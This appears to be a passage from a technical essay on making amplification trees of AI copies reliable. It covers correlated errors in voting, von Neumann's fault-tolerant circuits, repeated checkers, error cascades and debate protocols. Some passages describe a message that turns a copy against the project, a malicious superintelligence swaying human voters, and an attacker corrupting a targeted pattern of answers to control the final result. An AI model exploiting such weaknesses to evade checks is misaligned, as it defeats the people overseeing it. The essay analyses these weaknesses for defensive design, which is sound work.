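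A shared starting state can also link failures on different questions, and the formula for θ(x) leaves out this link. If the person was worried about a sick child when engineers recorded that state, every copy in the tree is worried too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar effect in language models. When a model answered each question independently, its errors on different questions showed no detectable link. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, or shared examples in the prompt. The obvious precaution is to train the model on the person's work from many days and to vary the starting state from copy to copy.

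### Shared errors among language models

A language model that always picks its most likely next word gives the same answer every time. Each θ is then 0 or 1, so voting doesn't help. Models normally choose their words partly at random, but their answers can still vary little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude simulated each voter five times, and for more than 99% of voters it cast the same vote every time.

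*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of small open models. On school mathematics problems, one copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one copy in a team of 30 was right 54% of the time. Voting closed almost none of that gap because it kept selecting the model's most common answer. When the copies made rough numerical estimates, errors they all shared made up about 87% of the squared error. The corresponding figure for casino visitors is about half, counting only each person's own lasting bias. The models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which lowers their accuracy, so these results are probably worse than usual.

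Majority voting can do harm on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it lowered a small Qwen model's chance of success on 57% of difficult science problems, even though the model's overall accuracy rose from 34% to 37%. Voting does harm on questions with θ above one half, where the model usually answers incorrectly.

According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), models that reason step by step make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are more often the same. This makes voting less effective. A better way of choosing among the answers would help only up to a point. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the right answer appeared among a model's 16 attempts in only 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong. In the rest, even a perfect judge would have failed because none of the attempts was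 right.

Errors also coincide between models from different companies, so the natural response of mixing such models does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

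Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges from seven model families, ρ was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independence predicts fewer than one such case. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human annotators, so some of those questions may simply be ambiguous. Human annotators scored between 4 and 6 on the same measure.

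A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

All of this is consistent with a voting system completing the million-step puzzle without a mistake. Voting fails on questions that mislead models, but the puzzle consisted of tiny moves that the model nearly always got right, so no step had θ near one half.

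Failures can also be linked within a single piece of work. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five leading models repeat a simple operation many times in one answer, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, whereas independent errors would have reduced it by the same factor with each extra step. The data ruled out independent errors in all 19 combinations of model and task.

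A formula that fits these results makes the error rate per step grow with the number of steps *N*:

accuracy = exp(−β*N*α^(*N*−1)).

If β is 10⁻⁴ and α is 1.05, accuracy is 95% at 50 steps but only 29% at 100, where independent errors would still give 99%. This favours trees, because each consultation starts afresh and the problem can't build up from one to the next. It is also a reason to keep consultations short, including those where a copy has to read a long list of replies.

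### Evidence with a common flaw

A tree can fail through shared errors even if every copy reports its findings correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this problem for teams of AI agents that assess whether a new AI system is safe. Its example is ten research papers that all suggest the system isn't secretly working against its developers, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

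Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before we read any papers, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the system is safe, and has an even chance of being favourable if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability that the system is unsafe to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers would be favourable whether or not the system is safe, that probability is about 9%.

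In a tree, ten copies might read these papers and each give a fair summary. The copy who combines the summaries would have to notice that the papers depend on the same theory. If the summaries don't mention this, no copy given them could notice it, and if several copies voted, they would all choose the same wrong answer.

The paper traces these links to shared training among agents, shared biases among reviewers, and shared research methods. It adds that results can be linked as a group even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. Existing schemes for splitting up questions, including amplification, mostly assume that the answers are easy to combine. That is true of adding three products, but not of weighing evidence. A tree could do better if every answer came with a list of its assumptions, but this would make messages longer, which conflicts with keeping them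 too small to contain an attack.

### Making the copies differ

The most promising remedy is to use different people. Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty functions of two people, both fail with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

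Two copies of one person fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The difference is the variance of that person's failure rate across questions, which can't be negative. For two different people, the difference is the covariance of their failure rates, which can be negative if they find different questions hard, so they may fail together less often than chance.

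How much it helps to imitate several people instead of one depends on how many weaknesses they share. Suppose two people each always fail on a fixed set of questions, one in every 10,000. If the two sets are unrelated, both people fail on about 10 questions in a billion. If half of each set is shared, both fail on about 50,000 in a billion. Finding people who share few weaknesses therefore matters more than finding many people. Engineers might also train all the imitations from one language model, and the imitations would then share that model's weaknesses.

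Rewording the question takes less work, but the evidence for it is weak. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test in which models answered the same multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. Even when all eight answers agreed, they were right only 30% to 66% of the time. Rewording probably works best against bad inputs that depend on a particular phrase, and worst against beliefs the person would bring to any version of the question.

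Having copies use different methods can do more to prevent shared mistakes. In the multiplication example, a copy who checks 50 × 5019 by halving 501,900 is unlikely to make the same slip as one who multiplies. Results with language models are mixed. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) compares two methods for having models plan a series of steps. With a Qwen model, both methods failed to pick an available correct plan on 15 tasks, and they chose the same wrong plan on 14 of them. With GPT-4o mini, one method failed in this way on 22 tasks, and the other chose the same wrong plan on only 5 of them.

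An extreme version of this remedy pairs a complicated system with a very simple one. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is a simple hard-wired circuit. Either one can shut down the reactor.

Nobody could claim that the main system has no faults, but the backup is simple enough that it might have none. Let *p*_A be the probability that the main system fails when needed, and *p*_B the probability that the backup has any design fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby prove that both fail with probability of at most

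*p*_A × *p*_B.

Multiplying *p*_A by *p*_B is valid here because *p*_B describes the backup's design, which doesn't depend on the emergency. If *p*_A is one in 1,000 and *p*_B is 1%, the combined failure rate is at most one in 100,000. Errors in the two estimates may still be linked, for example if engineers misunderstood the same requirement when assessing both systems.

A tree could use the same idea wherever a simple program can check a copy's answer and block a bad one. Such a program can check arithmetic and formal proofs, but not advice about economic policy. Suppose copies fail once in 10,000 consultations and there is a 1% chance that the checking program has a flaw. Because the whole tree uses the same program, there is a 99% chance that no failures get through and a 1% chance that up to 100,000 per billion consultations do. The average is at most 1,000 per billion, all from the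 case where the program is flawed.

### How to measure θ

Researchers could measure how failures are spread by enlarging the test described earlier, in which experts check a random sample of answers from small trees. If a model got 1% of 100,000 questions wrong, the researchers would put each of those 1,000 questions to 50 fresh copies.

Some care is needed in reading the results, because a question that always defeats the copies is ten times as likely to turn up among the failures as one that defeats them 10% of the time. Suppose 300 of the failures are on questions with θ = 100% and 700 are on questions with θ = 10%. The original sample must then have contained about 300 questions of the impossible kind and 7,000 of the merely difficult kind. From this, the researchers could calculate that:

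- the repeat rate is 37%
- a vote of three would cut the failure rate from 1% to about 0.5%
- no amount of voting would bring it below 0.3%.

Researchers could then repeat the test with copies that start from different days, imitations of different people, reworded questions and different methods. The change that lowers the repeat rate most is the best remedy for that kind of question. They should also return a few hundred of the questions to the real person after a month, to see whether the model and the person have the same weaknesses.

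A less demanding method is available for questions on which copies often fail. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) assumes that a model's chances of success on different questions follow a beta distribution, a standard curve that can be bell-like or U-shaped, and uses it to calculate where voting stops helping. But a curve fitted to common mistakes is a poor guide to the very few questions that every copy might get wrong.

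Loss of good faith is too rare for a sample of 100,000 to catch. But if testers find a message that turns one copy against the project, they can show it to 100 fresh copies. If three turn, a majority vote of three copies would fail on that message only about once in 400 tries. If all 100 turn, the only protection is to keep the message out of the tree or have someone different read it.

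## Reliable results from unreliable parts

Computer engineers had to deal with rare failures adding up long before anyone proposed an amplification tree. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often failed, and a few hours of work used them trillions of times. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann showed that such a machine can still give reliable answers if its parts are good enough and it corrects errors as it runs. Christiano's reliability amplification attempts to do the same for a long deliberation.

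### Restoring agreement at every stage

Von Neumann considered machines built from majority gates, which take three inputs, each 0 or 1, and output the value that at least two of them share. Each gate misfires with probability ε, independently of the others, and then outputs the opposite value. Even if ε is only 1%, a signal copied through 100 gates in a row comes out wrong 43% of the time.

Von Neumann's remedy was to carry every signal in several copies and compute each step separately on each copy. Before the next step, the results go through a layer of majority gates, which corrects the wrong copy if one of three has failed. A single vote at the end would help little, because most of the copies would probably be wrong by then.

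The gates in the extra layer misfire too, so they might add more errors than they remove. Suppose each of a gate's three inputs is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. As in a vote among three agents, the majority is then wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The output is wrong if the majority is right and the gate misfires, or if the majority is wrong and the gate works. Adding the two cases gives

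*p*′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

To see what happens over many layers, let *d* = 1 − 2*p*. This is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a coin flip. The formula becomes

*d*′ = (1 − 2ε) × *d*(3 − *d*²)/2.

When *d* is small, *d*² hardly matters, and each layer multiplies *d* by about 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). The signal survives only if this factor is greater than 1, which means that ε must be below 1/6. Setting *d*′ = *d* then gives the error rate at which the signal settles:

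*p* = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))].

| Chance that a gate misfires (ε) | Error rate after many layers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% |

The error rate never falls below ε, because the last gate can always misfire. The person at the root of a tree is in the position of the last gate, so redundancy lower down does not make that person's own mistakes rarer.

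### From keeping a signal to computing with it

A machine also has to compute, and computing spreads errors. A gate with three inputs may give a wrong output if any of them is wrong. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability at most *u* = ε + 3η, and the next majority layer has to bring the error rate back down to η:

η = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*u*² − 2*u*³).

This is possible only if ε is below about 0.0073, the figure von Neumann gave. He assumed that every wrong input spoils the output, so the figure is cautious. In 1991 Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller found the exact limit for circuits shaped like trees, in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate. Such circuits can reliably compute any function of 0s and 1s if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is above. William Evans and Leonard Schulman later extended the result to gates with any odd number of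 inputs. The limit is about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven.

The cautious calculation also works for a tree of consultations in which each person relies on ten subanswers and any wrong one spoils the result. Replacing 3η with 10η lowers the limit on ε to about one in 1,300. This is stricter than the limit of one in 300 from the earlier comparison of amplification and voting, which left out mistakes in combining answers and in voting. Careful people probably make honest mistakes in between one in a thousand and one in ten consultations, which is too often to meet the stricter limit with votes of three. The tree could still work, because many wrong subanswers do no harm and larger votes tolerate more mistakes.

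### The price in parts and depth

The formula for *p*′ requires three independent inputs, so each must come from its own copy of the subtree below it. Tripling every branch of a tree nine levels deep multiplies the number of consultations at the bottom level by 3⁹, or about 20,000. A tree of a billion consultations would grow to about 20 trillion.

Von Neumann found a method that needs fewer parts. It carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and mixes the wires at random between stages so that errors don't stay together. His example was a machine with 2,500 tubes, each used every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine must get about 14 trillion operations right in a row. He calculated that if its parts failed once in 200 uses, every signal would need a bundle of about 14,000 wires to reach that reliability.

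Later mathematicians showed that the number of parts has to grow only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size, and the depth by a constant factor. Evans and Schulman proved that some extra depth is unavoidable. Logarithmic growth suits large trees well, since making the computation a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of copies per step.

### People in place of gates

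These results depend on assumptions that hold better for circuits than for people:

| Assumption | In a circuit | In a tree of consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | A fair approximation for worn-out tubes | Often false, because copies find the same questions hard |
| Each step has a known right output | The design determines it | True of arithmetic but not of most advice |
| Outputs are easy to compare | Two signals match or they don't | Two good answers may have no words in common |
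| Parts are equally capable | No gate can outwit another | True of copies of one person, doubtful for a mixed team |

Christiano named three differences between his scheme and ordinary redundant computation. The first is that the copies have to build a consensus, which they can't do in his example, where nobody can tell one bad answer from 99 good ones. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano et al., 2026) proves a general version of this.

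Suppose one of a hundred possible answers is bad, and the copies choose among them at random. Even a million of their answers wouldn't show which one is bad, because each answer is equally likely to be chosen. This is true even though ninety-nine of the hundred are good. To identify the bad answer, the copies need other information, such as a test result or a relevant fact.

The second difference is that the agents need balanced abilities. A faulty gate controls only its own vote. In Christiano's extreme case, the bad agent is a malicious superintelligence. If it can usually persuade two humans to vote with it, a vote of three makes failure about three times as likely instead of much rarer.

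The third is that agents who argue about answers have less time to think. Redundancy in a circuit requires extra parts, but each gate still does its original job. A tree could get closer to this by sending proposals to fresh copies who have their own fifteen minutes to judge them. The judges would then have to work out from a short message what the proposers had learned, which is hard if the messages must be too small to contain an attack.

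### A million moves in a row

The closest test so far of von Neumann's scheme with language models is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin gave their system, MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each agent made one move. Its instructions included the whole strategy, which was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve that disc, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The agent received the last move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got about 0.22% of steps wrong in preliminary tests, so without voting about 2,300 of the million moves would have been wrong.

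For each move, the system kept asking new agents until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, a vote that stops at a lead of *k* picks the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*).

This predicts about five wrong moves in the whole puzzle with a lead of two, and about one chance in ninety of any wrong move with a lead of three. A task of a billion steps with the same error rate would need a lead of four to succeed more than 95% of the time. The required lead therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which matches the logarithm in the theory of circuits.

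The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Long answers tended to come from agents whose reasoning had become confused and circular. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Before that, the number had been well above the one or two expected if errors were independent.

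One move still needed 18 votes. Several agents read a stack of discs from the wrong end and identified disc 14 as the top disc instead of disc 2. The right answer eventually got more votes, but nobody knows why this position was so much harder than the others.

The cost depends heavily on the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects about $3,500 for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano got 36% of steps wrong, so it would need a lead of 29 votes and cost about $42,000. A small Llama model got every step in the sample wrong, so more votes could not correct its errors.

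Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the achievement as the flawless execution of a known plan. That is the easy case for fault tolerance, partly because correct agents always give the same move and the current position contains everything the next agent needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones, and starting afresh at each move avoids this problem. A person in a tree who asks how a city should reduce traffic may have the fresh start but has none of the other advantages.

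A smaller experiment by the same researchers comes closer to amplification. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. So voting can also work for choosing how to divide a question, at least in arithmetic.

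### A much shorter puzzle on which voting fails

The strongest criticism so far comes from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), which tested the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves. Two groups of *n* coloured pieces on a single row have to change places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The models again received the strategy in advance.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, voting until one answer led by three votes solved the 143-move version in 76% of runs, but the 168-move version in only 16%. The model almost never failed on most moves. But on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. On the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on every move that Pushkin and Abbé tested.

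The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work. A million steps with an error rate of 0.2% are much easier than 168 steps that include one the model usually gets wrong. Pushkin and Abbé didn't use MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers, but they doubt that it would catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

Their own method gives the model slightly more context. When agents disagree about a move, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on the move where these plans overlap. A wrong move sometimes leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the mistake. The method raised the success rate on the 168-move version to 56% and solved a 195-move version in 76% of runs.

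The smallest steps made some errors impossible to notice, and the remedy was to let each agent see more. This is a problem for Christiano's plan to protect copies by showing them as little as possible. The hard moves also differed greatly between models, which suggests that using a mix of models might get past many of them.

### When another check helps

Several theorems published in 2026 give conditions under which repetition improves reliability. In *Odds Law*, a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

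Λ = β/α.

If Λ is 4, an answer with odds of 99 to 1 has odds of 396 to 1 after passing one check. Each further check it passes multiplies the odds by 4 again, provided the checks' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is right. If Λ is 1, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so even a thousand checks leave the odds unchanged.

Take a tree of 1.1 billion consultations, each right 99% of the time when it has correct subanswers. For a 99% chance that every consultation is right, each answer must pass the following number of checks:

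| Λ | Checks per answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 1.1 | 219 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 |

The tree needs more work than the table shows, because checkers also reject right answers. If β is 80% and α is 20%, Λ is 4, but a right answer passes all 16 checks less than 3% of the time. The tree would have to produce about 36 answers to each question for one to pass.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a judge who compares two answers. If the judge picks the better one with probability ½ + σ, and *r* comparisons are independent given the two answers, a majority of them picks the worse one with probability at most e^(−2*r*σ²). A judge who is right 60% of the time is good enough in principle, but getting the error below 10⁻¹¹ takes about 1,270 comparisons, compared with about 80 for a judge who is right 90% of the time.

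They also tested selection on 500 repair tasks from real software projects. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67% of the tasks in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79%. Other model calls, which criticised and compared the attempts without seeing the hidden tests, chose a correct one on 76.4%. This is encouraging, because two correct repairs needn't look alike. But results varied with the quality of the judge. In one test with a different model, a judge with access to the project's code captured 40% of the possible gain, compared with 24% without it. In another, a judge with the wrong preferences gave worse results than using no judge.

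Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers running one checker many times and taking the majority verdict. This makes the verdict more consistent if the runs are independent and the checker accepts each item either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third of the time. It doesn't change the checker's standards, so if the checker usually accepts a certain wrong answer, the majority will accept that answer almost every time.

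Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that extra checks reduce errors exactly when the checker is less likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, the same condition as Λ > 1. They also tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. It completed 51 of 100 chains correctly without checks, and 99 of 100 when a program checked every fourth step and sent it back to redo any faulty stretch. The checked runs cost about one and a half times as much as a single unchecked run. However, the model's error rate varied sharply from step to step, so an average didn't describe its errors well.

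That variation matters for checkers too, because a good average can hide a few wrong answers that always pass. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and each check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of most wrong ones. But one wrong answer in a thousand is so persuasive that every check accepts it. Whenever a check rejects an answer, the tree tries again. Out of a billion accepted answers, the number of wrong ones is:

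| Checks per answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million |
| 1 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 28,000 |

The first few checks remove nearly all the ordinary mistakes. After about five, more checks do harm, because they sometimes reject right answers but never reject the persuasive wrong ones. Λ is slightly less than 1 for the persuasive wrong answers, although its average is well above 9. Going below 13,000 would take a different kind of check that these answers sometimes fail.

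## Does one wrong answer reach the top?

Some wrong answers will get past every check in a tree of a billion consultations. Whether they matter depends on what the people higher up do with them. When Christiano warned that failures could cascade, he assumed that one bad subanswer always spoils the answer built on it. If a bad subanswer did so only one time in twenty, adding levels to the tree would hardly affect its reliability.

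### A threshold for cascades

Let the pass-up probability *s* be the chance that one wrong subanswer makes the parent's answer wrong when it would otherwise have been right. A mistake made ℓ levels below the root has to get past ℓ people in turn, which happens with probability *s*^ℓ. If each person asks *b* subquestions, there are *b*^ℓ consultations at that level, and each goes wrong by itself with probability ε. Adding up the levels gives the expected number of errors that reach the root:

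ε × [1 + *bs* + (*bs*)² + … + (*bs*)^*d*].

This is only a first-order approximation. It considers wrong answers one at a time and gives every parent the same *s*. For ten subquestions per person and nine levels, it gives:

| Pass-up probability (*s*) | *bs* | Expected errors at the root | Share that start on the bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | just under 2ε | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10ε | 10% |
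| 0.2 | 2 | about 1,000ε | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | about 1.1 billion ε | 90% |

The product *bs* is the average number of a person's subanswers that would each spoil the result if wrong. If *bs* is below 1, the total stays under ε/(1 − *bs*) however deep the tree is. If *bs* is above 1, the total grows with every extra level, eventually by a factor of about *bs* each time.

If people make honest mistakes in 1% of consultations, the final answer is wrong about 2% of the time in the first row and up to 10% of the time in the second. In the third row, the formula predicts that ten errors will reach a single answer, so it is almost certainly wrong.

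The last column shows where extra care would help most. When *s* is 0.05, half of the errors that reach the top come from the root consultation, and the billion consultations at the bottom contribute almost none. When *s* is 0.2, the bottom level contributes as much as all the other levels combined.

### Proofs, searches and averages

The value of *s* depends mostly on how the parent uses the answers. Suppose a parent wants to know whether a large number is prime. It divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and asks ten copies to each check one range for a factor. If all ten answer "no", the parent concludes that the number is prime. If there is only one factor to find and a copy misses it, the parent wrongly calls the number prime, so *s* is 1 for that mistake.

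The opposite mistake, reporting a factor that isn't one, is almost harmless because the parent can try the division and see that it fails. A search therefore has a low *s* for false finds. It has a high *s* for missed ones, unless there are several things to find and any of them would do. A tree used to find a cure or a proof can still work despite many bad suggestions, but one used to check that a design has no dangerous flaw is unreliable if its copies make many oversights.

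Averaging shrinks errors but doesn't eliminate them. If every parent averages ten estimates, one estimate that is too high by 50 makes its parent's average too high by 5. One level up, the error is 0.5, and after nine levels it is a billion times smaller than the original. But averaging does not reduce a bias that all the copies share. A single absurd value can also distort an average. If one of a billion estimates is ten billion and the rest are 10, the average is about 20, while the median is still 10.

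### Votes, and where the errors fall

In a vote among three, *s* rises as errors become more common. It is close to zero when they are rare, because one wrong vote doesn't change the result if the other two are right.

A tree with 19 levels of three-way votes has 3¹⁹, or about 1.16 billion, answers at the bottom. Each person above them reports the majority of the three answers directly below. Suppose 40% of the bottom answers, about 465 million, are wrong at random, and the people above count the votes correctly. If they also made mistakes, von Neumann's noise threshold would apply again. The share of wrong answers falls to 35% after one vote, 28% after two and 10% after four. After eight votes it is below one in a billion, so the root is practically certain to be right.

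An attacker who can choose which answers to corrupt needs far fewer wrong answers. To make the root wrong, two of the three answers below it must be wrong, then two of the three below each of those, and so on to the bottom. That takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 wrong answers at the bottom level, or 0.045% of them. In a single vote among all 1.16 billion, the attacker would have to corrupt more than half, about 1,100 times as many. Splitting a vote into levels makes it manageable for people with little time, but also makes the result much easier for an attacker to control.

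Random errors would almost never fall in such a pattern. An attacker who knows how the tree assigns questions could produce it, and so could a bad input that turns up mainly in one part of the problem. We therefore can't infer much about the final answer from the number of failures in a tree unless we also know where they are.

A result that stays the same despite a small share of wrong answers is also easier to check. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if changing at most a given fraction of its human judgements never changes the output. The tree of votes is robust to any change in less than 0.045% of its bottom answers. If the root is wrong, at least 0.045% of the bottom answers must be wrong, and a random sample of about 6,600 would include a wrong answer with 95% probability. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that the result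 is right, but a sample with errors proves little, because hundreds of millions of scattered errors may not change the result.

Chen and colleagues prove that an untrusted AI system can convince a person of a robust result using far fewer human judgements than the full computation requires. In one version, the number of judgements depends only on how robust the result is. Later questions often depend on earlier answers, so their method makes the system commit to its record of questions and answers before the person chooses what to check. Otherwise the system could change the record to suit the check.

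Not every computation has such a shortcut. If the output depends on every judgement being right, the person has to check them all. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness, because human judgement is unreliable and a result that one slip can overturn isn't worth much. That is a good reason to build robust trees, but the tree for a given problem may still not be robust. For example, a long chain of necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong.

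### Two conditions from the theory of debate

Researchers studying debate between AI systems have had to limit the same kind of error growth. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a long computation that relies on human judgement at many steps. One system carries out the computation and states at each step how likely a person would be to say yes. The other system may challenge one step, and people then check only that step.

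One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the second system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

The estimate can be slightly off at every step without anyone noticing. Over a million steps, errors of one in a million could add up to a completely different conclusion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore require the computation to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of a yes shifts by at most δ on every human judgement, the probability that the final answer is yes shifts by less than *K*δ.

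For a tree of consultations, the sum in the pass-up model is a rough estimate of *K*. It is about 2 when *s* is 0.05, about 1,000 when *s* is 0.2, and equal to the number of consultations when *s* is 1. When *K* is larger, the raters' verdict has to match the estimate more closely. Measuring a share twice as precisely takes four times as many raters, so the number of human judgements grows with *K*². Going from a *K* of 2 to 1,000 requires about 250,000 times as many. The constants are also large enough that the published protocol, taken literally, needs millions of judgements even when *K* is 1. The result is therefore more useful for showing which computations people could check than for planning an experiment.

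In that protocol, the first system must write out the whole computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) allows the argument to stay in tree form, with the debaters following only one branch. This raises a problem, as the search for a factor shows. A dishonest debater can claim that a number is prime because none of the ten ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. The honest debater then knows that one of the ten claims is false, but can't say which.

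Prover-estimator debate addresses this by letting the honest debater be uncertain. The "prover" splits the claim into parts, and the "estimator" gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so they can't gain much by picking one.

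This lets the estimator defeat a dishonest argument by spreading a little doubt over many claims, but the same tactic could defeat an honest one. An honest argument is certain to survive only if a little doubt about each part leaves little doubt about the whole. The formal condition is called ρ-stability. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer built on them must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide. The number ρ is a worst-case version of *bs*. (The original 2025 definition contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.)

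When a conclusion needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10. ρ can be much smaller when the conclusion depends on a majority. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the chance that a quarter of them are wrong is at most 4ε. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

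Suppose all ten copies make the same mistake together with probability ε. If the parent relies on their subanswers at all, it is also wrong with probability ε, so ρ can't be less than 1. The pass-up model leaves out such cases because it counts errors one at a time. Errors die out on their way up only if the copies fail at least partly independently, or if the parent has some other way to check their subanswers.

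The debate is designed to reject any unstable argument, even a correct one. This is safe, but it makes the method useless for problems where nobody can find a stable argument. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The theory also works only when each step has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's effort grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim.

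### Injected errors and measured teams

No one has measured *s* in a tree of human consultations. The nearest evidence from people is Ought's trial with film reviews, where 9 of 25 false claims got through under one way of combining the judges' verdicts and only one under another. The trial wasn't designed to measure *s*, but if we treat those shares as values of *s*, *bs* for a person with ten subquestions would be 3.6 or 0.4, one above the threshold and the other below it.

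There is more data on teams of AI agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams the same questions with and without a planted error. The questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the teams used six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. When a single agent received false information, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When every agent that read the shared input received the false information, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Accuracy in one team of closely connected agents fell from 38% to 8%.

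The small drop is encouraging because it suggests that teams often absorb one agent's mistake. We would expect the large drop if copies that share an error can't correct one another. But these teams were small, and a 3-point loss across a whole team could become much larger in a tree nine levels deep.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a team's behaviour from measurements of single agents. They estimated how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains errors, then multiplied these responses along the paths between agents. Their formula is a matrix version of the pass-up sum that tracks several kinds of error. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. The formula predicted sizes less accurately than rankings. So we might be able to use a measured *s*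 to judge which of two trees is more fragile before we can use it to predict how often either will fail.

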